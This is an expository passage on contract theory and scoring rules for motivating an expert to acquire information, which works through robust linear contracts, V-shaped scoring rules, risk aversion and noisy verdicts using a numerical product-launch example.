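The bonus of 10 can also be the better choice for a company that cares about its average profit. Suppose the company believes that the expert has the known experiment and may also be able to skim the trade press and be right 51 per cent of the time. The bonus of 10 earns the company 65 in either case, because skimming would bring the expert only 5.1. The bonus of 4 earns it 71 if he cannot skim and 48.46 if he can. The larger bonus therefore earns more on average if the chance that he can skim is above about 27 per cent.

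A company that knew this much could do better still by offering 4.09, just enough to make the known experiment pay better than skimming, and keeping 70.91. But an expert with a free method that was right 52 per cent of the time would again abandon the experiment.

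## Why the best contract limits the decisions an expert is paid on

The bonus of 10 protects a company that can only launch or hold back. When more decisions are available, paying the expert a share of whatever the company earns can be needlessly expensive, and the company may do better to base his pay on only some of those decisions. In what Carroll calls a restricted-investment contract, the expert picks one decision from a shortened list and receives a reward proportional to what that decision would earn in the true state. Carroll's 2019 theorem is that, under quite general conditions, the contract with the highest guarantee has this form.

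When the best list includes every decision, the contract is an ordinary linear one. Carroll notes that this happens only in special cases. The launch example is one of these cases until the company gets a third option.

### A gamble that makes research dearer

Suppose the company can also build a large factory before the launch. Launching with the factory earns slightly more than launching without it if the product is good, but loses money if the product is bad.

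| Decision | Good product | Bad product |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 104 | −50 |
| Launch | 100 | 0 |
| Hold back | 50 | 50 |

At belief q, the gamble earns 154q − 50 on average, which beats launching only if q is above about 0.926, so the company would gamble only when it is nearly certain that the product is good. The known experiment can give the company that certainty, so the gamble raises the value of perfect information from 75 to 77.

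If the company pays the expert a share of the gamble too, limited liability becomes a problem when the product is bad. In each state, the company can subtract no more than the worst decision would earn there. For a good product, that is still 50. For a bad product, the worst decision now loses 50, so the company has to add 50 before it works out the expert's share, or an expert who recommended gambling would owe it money. With a share of 0.2, the payments are:

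| Recommendation | All three decisions on the list: good / bad | Gamble left off the list: good / bad |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10.8 / 0 | not on the list |
| Launch | 10 / 10 | 10 / 0 |
| Hold back | 0 / 20 | 0 / 10 |

An expert who runs the known experiment collects 15.4 on average under the full list and 10 under the short one. Under the full list, he receives an extra flat 10 whenever the product is bad, which accounts for most of the difference but gives him no reason to work harder.

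The formula for linear contracts gives the effect on the guarantee. With all three decisions on the list, the amounts subtracted are 50 and −50, so B is 0 and S is 77. The best share is √(2/77), or about 0.16, and the guarantee is (√77 − √2)², or about 54.2. The company has gained an opportunity, but the best guarantee it can get by paying on all three decisions is 54.2, down from 57 before the addition.

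If the contract leaves the gamble off the list, the bonus returns to 10 and the guarantee to 57. The worst case is still a free customer survey that is right 80 per cent of the time. At a belief of 0.8, gambling earns 73.2 and launching earns 80, so the company launches as before. If the expert runs the known experiment, the company gambles on every good product, earns 77 on average and keeps 67 after paying him. It would have kept 64.6 under the best contract on the full list.

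The guarantee depends on which decision the company removes from the list. If it removed launching and kept the gamble, the guarantee would stay at 54.2, because the gamble's possible loss would still limit the subtraction.

A shorter list can also reduce what the company is guaranteed, because it ties the expert's pay less closely to the company's earnings. Suppose a successful gamble earned 300 instead of 104. Paying on all three decisions would then guarantee the company about 139.6. If it paid only on launching and holding back, the best guarantee would be about 132.3, because the expert would have too little reason to find the information that matters for the gamble.

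### Following one report and paying on another

The company can still take the gamble if it is left off the list. In the version in Carroll's 2013 summary, the expert reports both the best of all the decisions open to the principal and the best decision on the shortened list. The principal follows the first report and bases the expert's pay on the second.

An expert who has learned that the product is good would name the gamble in his first report and launching in his second. The company gambles and earns 104. It pays him a fifth of what launching would have earned after the subtraction, which is 0.2 × (100 − 50) = 10.

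The expert's pay does not depend on his first report, so he neither gains nor loses by reporting honestly. If he carelessly names launching both times, he still collects 10, but the company earns 100 instead of 104. If he believes the probability is 0.8 and names the gamble, the company expects to earn 73.2 instead of 80. The theory relies on the convention that an indifferent expert does what the principal prefers.

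A company that doesn't want to rely on this can follow the second report instead. Its guarantee is still 57, because the worst case doesn't involve the gamble, but its profit when the expert runs the known experiment falls from 67 to 65. Alternatively, it could pay the expert a thousandth of what the recommended decision earns on the first report, adjusted as in the full list. This would cost about 0.08 on average and make honesty strictly better for the expert.

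The short list also gives the expert no reason to do research that bears only on the unpaid decision. Suppose his belief is 0.85 and further research would move it to 0.7 or 1 with equal probability. The company would launch at 0.7 and gamble at 1, so the research is worth 2 to the company on average. The expert would name launching from the short list in both cases, and his expected pay would remain 8.5. If the research requires any effort or expense from him, he won't do it.

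### Why a share and a list are enough

Neither of Carroll's two surveys proves the theorem for research, but one can reconstruct an argument from his reasoning about ordinary effort. The argument converts any contract into a restricted-investment contract whose guarantee is at least as high.

Let W(q) be the expert's convex pay curve under the original contract, and let U(q) be what the company's best decision earns at belief q. The company keeps U(q) − W(q).

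As with ordinary effort, the only limit on the expert's choice of experiment is that it must pay him at least F on average, where F is what he would have left after costs if he ran the known experiment. The contract's guarantee is therefore the lowest average of U − W over all experiments that meet this condition.

In the original example without the gamble, the quadratic rule multiplied by 20 pays the expert 15 on average if he knows nothing and 20 if he knows the state. The known experiment costs 2, so F is 18. The company keeps 50 − 15 = 35 if the expert knows nothing. If he knows the state, it keeps 80 on a good product and 30 on a bad one, for an average of 55. Learning the state therefore raises the expert's pay by 5 and the company's profit by 20, four times as much.

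In the worst case, the expert has a free method that reveals the state 60 per cent of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. He earns exactly 18 by using it, and the company keeps 35 + 4 × 3 = 47. With any other method that earns him 18, the company keeps at least 47.

The general step uses a standard fact of geometry, that a straight line (or a plane, in more dimensions) can touch a convex region at its lowest point without cutting into it. Applied here, it supplies a number λ, which is zero or more, and an amount for each state, whose average at belief q is β(q). Apart from degenerate cases, these satisfy

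U(q) − W(q) ≥ λW(q) + β(q)

at every belief, and λF plus the value of β at the prior equals the contract's guarantee. In the example, λ is 4, and the amounts are 0 for a good product and −50 for a bad one. At the prior, β is −25, and 4 × 18 − 25 = 47.

Rearranging the inequality gives

W(q) ≤ (U(q) − β(q)) / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the curve of a linear contract with share 1/(1 + λ) and state-dependent term β. The original contract pays no more than this linear contract at any belief, so the company can switch to the linear one without lowering the expert's floor. Under the new contract, the company's profit equals λ times the expert's pay plus β at every belief, and its guarantee is at least as high as before.

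For the quadratic rule, the replacement is a one-fifth share. The expert receives 20 for a right answer and 10 for a wrong one, and the guarantee is still 47. The replacement makes it clear that the company pays 10 whatever he says. Removing that 10 leaves the familiar bonus and raises the guarantee to 57. No multiple of the quadratic rule guarantees more than about 48.7.

In this example, every payment under the replacement contract is zero or more. In general, though, the share and the state-dependent term may require a negative payment for some decision in some state. The company removes those decisions from the list. The original contract never paid less than zero, so for each of its reports there is a decision, or a mixture of decisions, that pays at least as much in every state and can stay on the list. This preserves the expert's floor. The company can still follow the best of all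 decisions, including those removed from the list, so it earns at least what the paid decision would have brought it.

### What the theorem assumes

The last step works only if the company can carry out every mixture used in the argument. It often can. For example, launching in half the country earns 75 if the product is good and 25 if it is bad, which is halfway between launching and holding back. The assumption matters most when a mixture belongs on the list but one of the decisions it combines does not. Putting half the money into the gamble and holding back the other half earns 77 or 0. A contract that subtracts nothing for bad products can pay the expert on this mixture but not on the whole gamble.

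If the company can't divide its money this way, it could toss a coin to choose between the two decisions. In *Contracts for acquiring information*, Clark and Reggiani object that such mixtures may not be verifiable. An outsider can see that the company gambled, but not that the coin toss gave it an even chance of holding back. The two-report version weakens this objection, because a contract can state the average payment for each state and leave the company free to make a different decision without tossing a coin. The objection still applies in full if the contract can refer only to what the company did and earned.

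A linear contract can fail if the expert is risk-averse and the list of decisions he is paid on is long. With all three decisions on the list and a share of 0.2, recommending a launch pays him 10 whether the product is good or bad. Suppose he believes the product is good with probability 0.4. Recommending that the company hold back would pay him 20 with probability 0.6, or 12 on average, but he may prefer the certain 10. The company would then launch and earn 40 on average, instead of the 50 it would earn by holding back.

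The short list removes this safe option. Under the bonus of 10, the known experiment guarantees a payment, and a cautious expert would give it up only for a shortcut that is right more than 80 per cent of the time. His caution raises the company's worst case here, but could lower it if the decisions were different or the known experiment left him in doubt.

The guarantee assumes that the expert starts with the same beliefs as the company, because the floor under his pay depends on what he expects to earn. Suppose he is already 90 per cent sure that the product is good, while the company puts the chance at 50 per cent. He expects to earn 9 by recommending a launch without research, while the known experiment would leave him with only 8, so he skips the research and recommends a launch. The company expects the launch to earn 50 and his bonus to cost 5, which leaves it with 45, less than the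 guaranteed 57. The guarantee fails in this way whenever he is more than 80 per cent sure of either state before he begins.

The company must be able to learn the state and prove it. It must also know what each decision on the list would have earned in that state, including decisions it did not take. For example, a company that gambles has to pay the expert based on what the launch it never made would have earned. Xia asks how much less able the principal is to provide incentives when a contract can refer only to noisy evidence about the state.

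### The contract when costs are known

Clark and Reggiani also study a principal who knows which experiments the expert can run and what each costs. They consider Pareto optimal contracts, where neither party can be made better off without making the other worse off. They show that every such contract consists of a fraction of output, a transfer that depends on the state, and a distortion.

The first two parts are also the main ingredients of Carroll's contract. The transfer serves the same purpose as the 50 that the launch company subtracts for a good product. The fraction rises as the set of experiments available to the expert grows, so an expert with more alternatives to careful research needs a larger stake in its results. In the launch example, the company similarly raises the share from 0.08 to 0.2 when it stops trusting its list of the expert's methods, but it does so because of a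 worst-case calculation, not a longer known list.

The distortion comes from the limits on payments. When a payment has already fallen to zero, the principal can't cut it further to discourage a particular mistake, but she can influence that mistake indirectly by adjusting other payments. How well this works depends on the costs of research. If making one kind of error rarer also lowers the cost of avoiding another, a reward for avoiding the first can partly replace the fine she can't impose for the second.

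To design the distortion, she has to know how these costs relate to each other. Clark and Reggiani find that the distortion takes a simple form, a transfer that depends only on the decision, if and only if the expert's cost is mutual information, a standard measure of how much an experiment reduces uncertainty on average.

Carroll's principal lacks this knowledge, so she cannot tailor payments to it. An adjustment that leads the expert to choose well among the experiments she knows about may lead him to choose badly if he has another one. Paying him a share of the payoff from the decision he is paid on limits the damage from any experiment, and shortening the list of such decisions deals with the bound on payments. Clark and Reggiani's contract uses information about the expert's costs, so it suits a company that can estimate them, while Carroll's is better for a company that can't.

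### How much pessimism is reasonable

Critics of this kind of theory often object that hardly anyone plans for the most extreme worst case. Carroll does not consider the objection serious, because hardly anyone attaches a probability to every possibility and maximises the average payoff either. Real decision-makers fall somewhere between the two.

Carroll's other defence is that the guarantee describes a property of linear contracts, not anyone's reasoning. This works well for ordinary effort, where people already use such contracts, but less well for research, where the best contract may require two reports and a carefully chosen list. Carroll also separates robustness from simplicity, noting that worst-case problems can have very complicated solutions and that lawyers often make contracts robust by listing contingencies one by one.

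The economist Tilman Börgers pointed out in 2017 that a contract with the best possible guarantee may still do needlessly badly outside the worst case. In the gamble, a company that pays the bonus of 10 is guaranteed 57 whether it follows only the expert's second report or follows his first. Following the first report earns the company 2 more when the expert runs the known experiment and, if he reports honestly, never earns it less. Carroll accepts the point but thinks that the simpler arrangement can still be worth studying.

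Another way to judge a contract is by the principal's regret, the gap between what she earns and what she could have earned in an ideal arrangement. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for the payment scheme that minimises her largest possible regret when she never finds out what information her experts could obtain, what it would cost them, or what they actually spent. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) places this work within robust contract design and gives linear contracts as its example.

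Judging contracts by regret answers part of the complaint about pessimism, because low profits don't count against a contract when the expert's methods were too poor or too expensive to allow anything better. In the original launch example, however, it leads to the same bonus of 10. With that bonus, the company falls at most 16 short of what it could earn by running the expert's best method itself, which happens when it could have made 73 and makes 57. The largest shortfall is 25 with the tailored bonus of 4, and 21 with a bonus of 20. The two tests agree here because the known experiment already ensures that the company could have made 73.

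A principal who mostly trusts her model of the expert can also choose to protect herself only against small errors in it. Carroll's survey describes work by Madarász and Prat on a seller who is slightly wrong about her customers. She starts with the prices that would be best if she were right, then gives buyers back a small fraction of her profit. If the error has size ε, the fraction she should return and her worst-case loss are both proportional to √ε, so reducing the possible error to a hundredth of its size reduces the worst-case loss only to about a tenth. Carroll and Delong Meng found an analogous result for ordinary effort and showed that no contract could make the loss shrink at a faster rate.

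## Scoring rules designed to make research worthwhile, 2020 to 2026

Carroll's principal keeps whatever she does not pay the expert, so she weighs each increase in his pay against what it brings her. By contrast, a teacher who uses marks to reward students for reviewing one another's work carefully gives up nothing herself, but she can't give more than full marks or less than zero. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) started from this problem in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* because the standard scoring rules handled it badly.

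The student can either do the work or report what he already believes. He does the work if it raises his average score by enough to justify the effort. The teacher doesn't know how much effort it takes him, so she looks for the proper rule under which the work raises his average score the most. He will do the work under that rule whenever he would under any other proper rule with the same cap on payments. Payments must be capped, because otherwise she could strengthen any incentive by scaling up every payment. She also has to compare his score with what he would get for doing nothing, because if she only wanted high scores for students who work, she could give everyone nearly full marks, which would leave them little reason to work.

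### Two cases with payments between 0 and 1

In the launch example, the prior is 0.5 and a customer survey is right 80 per cent of the time. Under a simple rule, the company pays the expert 1 for a right call and nothing for a wrong one. He earns 0.5 on average by guessing and 0.8 by running the survey, so the survey raises his expected pay by 0.30. Under the quadratic rule, it raises his expected pay by only 0.09. If the survey cost him 0.4, the company would have to raise its largest payment to 1.33 under the simple rule and to 4.44 under the quadratic rule to get him to run it.

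Now suppose only one product in ten is good, and the expert can run a screening test. All the good products pass it, and so do one in six of the bad ones. Of 100 products, 25 pass, and 10 of those are good. A pass therefore raises the probability that a product is good from 0.1 to 0.4, and a fail lowers it to 0.

Paying 1 for a right call gives the expert no reason to run this test. Even a product that passes is more likely to be bad than good, so he would call every product bad with or without the test and be right 90 per cent of the time. The quadratic rule gives him a small incentive to run it, raising his average pay from 0.91 without the test to 0.94 with it.

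The best rule offers him two bets. He can say that the probability of a good product is above 0.1 and collect 1 if the product is good, or say that it is below 0.1 and collect 1/9 if the product is bad. Before the test, his belief is 0.1 and each bet is worth 0.1. After a pass he takes the first bet, which is then worth 0.4, and after a fail he takes the second, which is then worth 0.111. His average is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.111 = 0.183, so the test gains him about 0.083.

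| Rule | Gain from the survey (prior 0.5) | Gain from the screening test (prior 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 for a right call | 0.30 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Two bets, equal at the prior | 0.30 | 0.083 |

### Why the best pay curve is V-shaped

Under the two-bet rule, the expert's pay curve consists of two straight lines that meet at the prior. No other shape rewards research more. Any proper rule's pay curve can be replaced with two straight lines joining its points at 0, the prior and 1. Because the original curve is convex, it never rises above these lines. The new curve is therefore at least as high at every posterior and equally high at the prior, so the expert gains at least as much from research. The payments also stay within their limits, because the largest payments are unchanged and the smallest can only rise.

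Li and colleagues call the resulting curve V-shaped and give a formula for the largest possible gain. This gain equals the average amount by which research raises the expert's belief above the prior across the possible results, counting any fall as zero, divided by the prior or 1 minus the prior, whichever is larger. It is 0.25 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.083 for the screening test and 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.30 for the survey.

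Zermeño Vallés had studied the reverse question of how little a principal can pay and still make known research worthwhile, and he also found a V-shaped curve. The tailored bonus of 4 is an example.

The principal needs to know only the prior to write the V-shaped rule. If one product in ten is good, the same two bets give the strongest incentive whatever test the expert has.

However, she learns little from this rule about how confident he is. Every report above 0.1 pays the same, so an expert who believes 0.4 loses nothing by reporting 0.9. Mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule solves this. If the quadratic rule makes up 1 per cent of the payment, the expert does best by reporting his exact belief, and the gain from the screening test falls only from 0.0833 to 0.0828.

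The quadratic rule has the advantage that the principal can use it without knowing the prior. Li and colleagues show that when the best rule would gain the expert c, the quadratic rule gains him at least c². The survey is the worst case, since the best rule gains him 0.3 and the quadratic rule gains him exactly 0.3², or 0.09. Li and colleagues also show that no rule chosen without knowledge of the prior can guarantee more than 8c²/(1 − 4c)², so the quadratic rule is within a constant factor of the best such rule. This is only weak support for the quadratic rule unless c is small, because the upper bound is below c only when c is less than about 0.067. The bound therefore does not rule out a much better rule for research like the survey or the screening test.

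### One effort that answers many questions

A reviewer usually has to judge several things at once. The obvious method, scoring each judgement and adding up the scores, can waste most of the incentive. Suppose the company asks an expert ten yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A single research effort covers all ten questions and reveals each answer with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

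If the company pays 0.1 for each right answer to the ten questions, an expert who guesses earns 0.5 on average. Research raises his chance of getting each answer right to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so he gains 0.05. Suppose the company instead lets him pick one question after his research and pays him 1 if he answers it correctly. His research settles at least one question with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so he earns 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.83 on average. He now gains 0.33 from research, and the most the company can pay is still 1.

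Suppose the list grows to a hundred questions but research still settles one on average, so that each is settled with probability 0.01. The gain from separate scoring then falls to 0.005 and shrinks towards zero as the list gets longer, while the gain from letting the expert choose stays above 0.3. Li and colleagues prove that some rule that lets the expert choose always achieves at least an eighth of the largest possible gain.

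The result depends on a single effort covering all the questions. An expert who could research them one at a time would stop as soon as he had settled one. For that case, Li and colleagues point to later work by Hartline and others, whose rule requires correct answers to several questions.

### When the principal does not know what the expert believes

A principal with the wrong prior puts the scoring rule's kink in the wrong place. For example, a conference reviewer may form a first impression from a paper's length, references and the grammar of its introduction, and the organisers don't know what that impression is. Chen and Yu's *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* looks for the best rule in such cases.

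They call a prior and an experiment together an information structure. The principal knows only a set of structures that includes the expert's own. Each structure gives a random posterior X, whose average E[X] is the expert's prior. The principal chooses the convex pay curve H, within the limits on payments, that makes the smallest gain from research in the set as large as possible:

maximise over H the minimum over X of E[H(X)] − H(E[X]).

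If the solution guarantees a gain of 0.05, an expert whose research costs less than 0.05 will do the research whichever structure in the set he has. The set must exclude structures that reveal nothing, because no rule can make research with them worthwhile.

When the principal knows the prior and is unsure only of the experiment, the V-shaped rule is still optimal. It gives the largest gain for every experiment with that prior, so it also gives the largest worst-case gain.

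When the prior is also uncertain but the set is finite, a linear program finds the best rule. The gains depend only on the curve's heights at the possible priors and posteriors, so these heights are the program's variables. The program maximises the smallest gain, subject to the slope rising from each point to the next, which keeps the curve convex. The resulting curve is made of straight segments.

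Suppose, for instance, that the company doesn't know whether its expert starts at 0.5 and can run the survey, or starts at 0.1 and can run the screening test. A V with its kink at 0.5 gains nothing in the screening case, and a V with its kink at 0.1 gains nothing in the survey case. The best rule has a kink at each prior:

| Reported probability | Pay if the product is good | Pay if it is bad |
|---|---|---|
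| Below 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| From 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Above 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Research gains the expert about 0.065 in either case. The quadratic rule guarantees only 0.03.

An infinite set, such as every prior between 0.01 and 0.99, is harder because a computer can't check every structure in it. Chen and Yu solve the linear program for an evenly spaced grid of priors and prove that the answer is nearly right for the priors in between. They show that when two structures give each combination of signal and state similar probabilities, their posteriors are similar, and so are their gains under any rule with capped payments. With payments between 0 and 1, a grid of 200 steps brings the guaranteed gain within 0.01 of the best possible. The method works when the experiment is known but the prior isn't, and for a family of structures in which the signal reveals the state with a fixed probability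 ρ and is otherwise a random draw from the prior.

In simulations with this family, Chen and Yu compared a rule computed on a grid of 50 steps with three standard rules, over priors from 0.01 to 0.99. When ρ was 0.25, the computed rule had a worst-case gain of 0.0149, against 0.0094 for the logarithmic rule, 0.0024 for the quadratic rule and zero for a V-shaped rule with its kink at 0.5. When ρ was 0.025, the logarithmic rule did best, with a worst-case gain of 0.000276, against 0.000058 for the computed rule. Weak signals barely move beliefs, so research often left the expert on a straight stretch between two kinks of the computed rule, where he gained almost nothing.

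These simulations capped only an honest expert's expected payment at each belief, so individual payments could be negative. With a prior of 0.5, the best rule under this looser limit pays the expert 1 for a right call and fines him 1 for a wrong one, which doubles his gain from the survey to 0.60. The logarithmic rule can be used only under the looser limit because its penalty for a confident mistake is unbounded.

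### A guarantee of effort is not a guarantee of profit

Chen and Yu, like Carroll, prepare for the worst case. Carroll protects the principal's profit against an expert who may have other methods and choose a worse one. Chen and Yu instead protect the expert's incentive to use the one method he has, when the principal doesn't know which method that is. Their calculation doesn't include how much the research is worth to her. Chen and Yu think this suits tasks such as peer grading and conference reviewing, where it is hard to say what each judgement is worth.

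The two approaches can lead to different contracts. Suppose again that one product in ten is good, but that a successful launch now earns 200, so the company launches if it thinks the probability that the product is good is above 0.25. A linear contract with a largest payment of 1 pays 1 for correctly recommending a launch and 1/3 for correctly recommending against one. Under this contract, running the screening test raises the expert's expected payment by 0.05, compared with 0.083 under the V-shaped rule.

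The expert might also have a second test, which is free but moves his belief only to 0.2 or 0. The company would hold back after either result, so this test is worthless to it. The V-shaped rule still rewards him for any movement away from the prior, so he gains 0.056 from the free test. If the screening test costs him 0.04, he nets only 0.043 from it, so he runs the free one. Under the linear contract, he gains nothing from the free test and nets 0.01 from the screening test, so he runs the screening test, even though this contract gives him a weaker incentive to run either test on its own.

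### Forecasting a number

The V-shaped rule also assumes that the expert does either a fixed piece of research or none. Wu lets him choose how precise to be. The expert forecasts a number, such as next year's sales, for a principal who has a fixed budget and no other use for the money. For most common distributions of forecasting error, including the normal, the best contract pays the whole budget if the forecast falls within a set margin of the truth and nothing otherwise.

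This follows from comparing the prize with a payment that declines gradually as the error grows, with the margin set so that both pay the same on average at the precision the expert now chooses. The prize pays more for small errors and less for large ones. Greater precision makes small errors more common, so it raises his average pay more under the prize than under the gradual payment. He is therefore at least as precise as before.

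The best margin depends on the expert's costs. Suppose the budget is 100, errors are normally distributed, and a forecast with a standard error of σ units costs him 10,000/σ, so halving the error doubles the cost. The company starts with no useful idea of what sales will be.

| Margin for winning the prize | Standard error the expert chooses | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | He does no research | 0 |
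| 150 | 250 | 45 |
| 207 | 207 | 68 |
| 400 | 263 | 87 |

A margin of 100 is so narrow that the expert gives up, and one of 400 is so wide that he can win with a sloppy forecast. With normally distributed errors, Wu's formula sets the margin equal to the standard error of the forecast it induces, so the expert wins about 68 per cent of the time. If he would refuse the contract at that margin, the margin has to be wider.

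A principal who can keep unspent money would still offer a prize of this kind if errors are normal, the expert is risk-neutral and his costs rise at a steady or increasing rate. But she would choose the margin differently. Margins of 150 and about 367 both lead to a standard error of 250, but the narrower one costs her 45 on average and the wider one 86.

### Experts who can stop part-way

Whitmeyer and Zhang give the expert still more freedom by letting him choose any experiment whose posteriors average to the prior. Each posterior has a cost that rises, at an increasing rate, with its distance from the prior, and the cost of an experiment is the average of these costs. In the launch example, suppose the cost is 8 times the squared distance. Learning the state completely then costs 8 × 0.5² = 2, as before, but the expert can also learn less at a lower cost.

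This freedom undermines the tailored bonus. With a bonus b for a right answer, an expert who moves his belief a distance x from 0.5 expects to earn b(0.5 + x) − 8x², which is largest when x is b/16. A bonus of 4 therefore moves his belief only to 0.75 or 0.25. He nets 2.5 this way, but would net only 2 by learning the state or by guessing. The company's decisions are worth 62.5 on average, and it keeps 59.5 after paying him, instead of the 71 it expected.

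To make the expert learn the state completely, the company has to raise the bonus to 8, which leaves it 67. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that, in general, the gaps between the expert's payments for different reports in the same state determine what he learns, so getting him to learn what the principal wants requires a specific set of gaps. If the company could fine the expert, it could pay him 2 for a right answer and charge him 6 for a wrong one. The gap would still be 8, but the research would cost the company only 2.

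The company can also avoid overpaying if the expert could earn enough elsewhere. An expert who could earn 6 elsewhere would need 8 to do this research even if the company could watch him do it, so the bonus of 8 doesn't overpay him. With two states and a risk-neutral expert, Whitmeyer and Zhang find that limited liability costs the principal money only when she asks for a lot of learning relative to the expert's costs and his outside earnings.

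They also allow the expert to walk away after doing the research. McCarthy's plan of selling him the business for 73 then fails, because an expert who found that the product was bad would not pay 73 for something worth 50. The side bet fixes this in the example, since it leaves him with 2 in either state after a right decision.

### Experts who dislike risk

An expert's risk aversion affects both which scoring rules are proper and how much research is worth to him. Liu and Saona assume the principal knows the expert's risk aversion, measured by a number θ that is zero if he is risk-neutral. As in Li and colleagues' problem, the expert can observe one signal at a cost the principal doesn't know, and payments must lie between 0 and 1.

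Their example has a prior of 0.5, a signal that moves the belief to 0.75 or 0.25, and a payment of 1 for a right call. A risk-neutral expert gains 0.25 from the signal. An expert with θ of about 0.69 would give up 0.263 for it, because he values both the higher expected pay and the lower uncertainty. But the gain shrinks towards zero as θ becomes large, because a very risk-averse expert judges a contract almost entirely by its worst outcome, which is zero with or without the signal.

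The best rule with two states still has its kink at the prior and depends only on the prior and θ, but the payments need adjusting. In the screening case, a risk-neutral expert is indifferent between the bets paying 1 and 1/9 at a belief of 0.1. A risk-averse expert with θ of 0.69 is indifferent at about 0.13, because at 0.1 he prefers the smaller, likelier prize.

State-dependent terms also affect incentives when the expert is risk-averse. The company could stay within the cap and still add 8/9 to every payment it makes when the product is bad. Liu and Saona adjust the payments with and without this addition so that honesty remains optimal, and they show that the version with the addition gives the expert a strictly stronger incentive.

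All this assumes that the principal knows θ. If she wants one rule that keeps experts honest however risk-averse they are, she can only ask which state is more likely and pay a fixed bonus if that state occurs. Her only other options are payments that ignore the report and some special treatment of complete certainty. The bonus rule has its kink at 0.5, so it gives the expert no reason to run the screening test.

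One way to keep an expert's risk aversion from affecting his report is to pay him in lottery tickets. His score sets his chance of winning a fixed prize, so he reports whatever gives him the best chance. Tsakas (2020), in *Robust scoring rules*, notes that economists sometimes use such scores for this reason.

### Asking for a belief without changing it

Tsakas wants to discourage research, so he looks for scoring rules under which respondents do best by learning nothing new and reporting honestly. A marketing team, for example, may want to know what consumers already believe about a new product. If it pays respondents for accuracy, they may look the product up before answering, and their answers will no longer represent people who weren't surveyed.

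Such rules exist for the same broad class of costs that Whitmeyer and Zhang use. For example, if research costs 8 times the squared movement in belief, the quadratic rule multiplied by 7 is such a rule. Research would raise the respondent's pay by 7 times the average squared movement but cost him 8 times that movement, so he does none. With a multiplier of 9, he would learn everything he could.

A V-shaped rule with its kink at the respondent's prior cannot achieve this, however small the payments. Even a bonus of 0.16 for a right call moves his belief by 0.16/16 = 0.01, because the kink rewards the first small step away from the prior and that step costs almost nothing.

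Tsakas shows, however, that scaling down any proper rule brings the reported belief as close to the original one as the investigator likes. She needs only a rough idea of the respondents' costs, provided that those costs belong to the same broad class. But smaller payments also give respondents less reason to be careful. With the quadratic rule divided by 10, a respondent who misstates his belief by 0.2 loses only 0.004 on average.

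### Learning the rule by repeated hiring

A principal who hires often can try to learn a good scoring rule from experience. Chen, Wu, Wu and Yang (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition*, study a principal who doesn't initially know what the expert can find out or what it costs him. In each round she announces a scoring rule, he chooses how much effort to make and submits a report, and she pays him after seeing the state. Her algorithm tries rules that might be profitable and sets payments slightly higher than her estimates require, so that an error in those estimates doesn't stop him from working.

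They measure its performance by regret, the total profit she loses compared with using the best rule from the start. Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), apart from factors that grow more slowly. The bound on average loss per round therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The regret bound does not depend on the number of states.

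The algorithm learns from the expert's responses, so the result holds only if he responds to each rule as if that round were the last. An expert who expected the company to hire him again might refuse to work for a bonus of 4, even when it was worth his while, so that the company would learn to offer 10. His methods and costs must also stay the same between rounds. If he finds a cheaper method after the company has settled on a rule, its earlier estimates are no longer accurate.

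## Research whose truth is revealed late, partly or never

The launch company can pay for a right answer only if, by the time the expert wants his money, it can establish whether the product was good. Often it can't, and the principal then needs to base payment on something else, such as an early, unreliable sign of the truth, or a discovery the expert brings her whose value she can see, or a proof from him that she can check.

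### Paying on an unreliable sign

Suppose an independent panel will test the product soon after the company decides, whether or not it launches. The panel's verdict is right 70 per cent of the time, for good and bad products alike. The company can't wait for the truth, so it pays the expert a prize if his answer matches the verdict.

An expert who guesses matches the panel half the time. One who runs the known experiment learns the state, but matches the panel only 70 per cent of the time because the panel makes mistakes. Research therefore raises his expected pay by a fifth of the prize, so the prize must be 10 to cover his cost of 2. He collects 7 on average, compared with 4 when the company could base his pay on the true state, so the company keeps 68 instead of 71.

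Xia studies such contracts for an expert who can choose among many experiments, at costs the principal knows. With two states, the principal can induce any research the expert can do by using any sign that carries some information about the true state. A noisier sign makes the research more expensive, without limit. If the panel were right 51 per cent of the time, the prize would have to be 200 and the expert would collect 102 on average, far more than his answer is worth.

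As before, fines would remove the extra expense. The company could pay the expert 5 for a match and charge him 5 for a mismatch. On average, research would then earn him exactly its cost of 2, and guessing would earn him nothing.

Xia also assumes that the expert can learn about the sign only by learning about the state. An expert who knew the panel's tastes could match its verdict without finding out whether the product was good.

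Xia's principal knows the expert's costs, so her contract is not robust in Carroll's sense. In the launch example, an unreliable sign does more harm when she lacks that knowledge. With a prize of t, the known experiment leaves the expert 0.7t − 2. A free method that is right with probability a matches the panel with probability 0.3 + 0.4a, so it tempts him if a is above 1 − 5/t. In the worst case, the company is left with

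77 − 250/t − 0.7t.

This is at most 50.5 (when t is about 18.9), barely more than the 50 the company earns by hiring nobody.

| Panel is right | Prize if methods are known | Average pay | Profit if methods are known | Best guarantee if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 4 | 4 | 71 | 57 |
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 70.5 | 55.8 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 68 | 50.5 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 63 | 42.4 |

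A company that knows the expert's methods gains from hiring him if the panel is right more than about 54 per cent of the time. A company that wants protection against unknown methods needs a panel that is right about 69 per cent of the time. The panel's errors weaken the link between the expert's accuracy and his pay, so he will give up more accuracy to save himself the same 2.

### Signs that blur the states together

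With three or more states, some signs can't buy certain research at any price. In an example of Xia's, restated here for products, a panel gives one of three ratings:

| Product | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Middling | 29% | 41% | 29% |
| Good | 0% | 41% | 59% |

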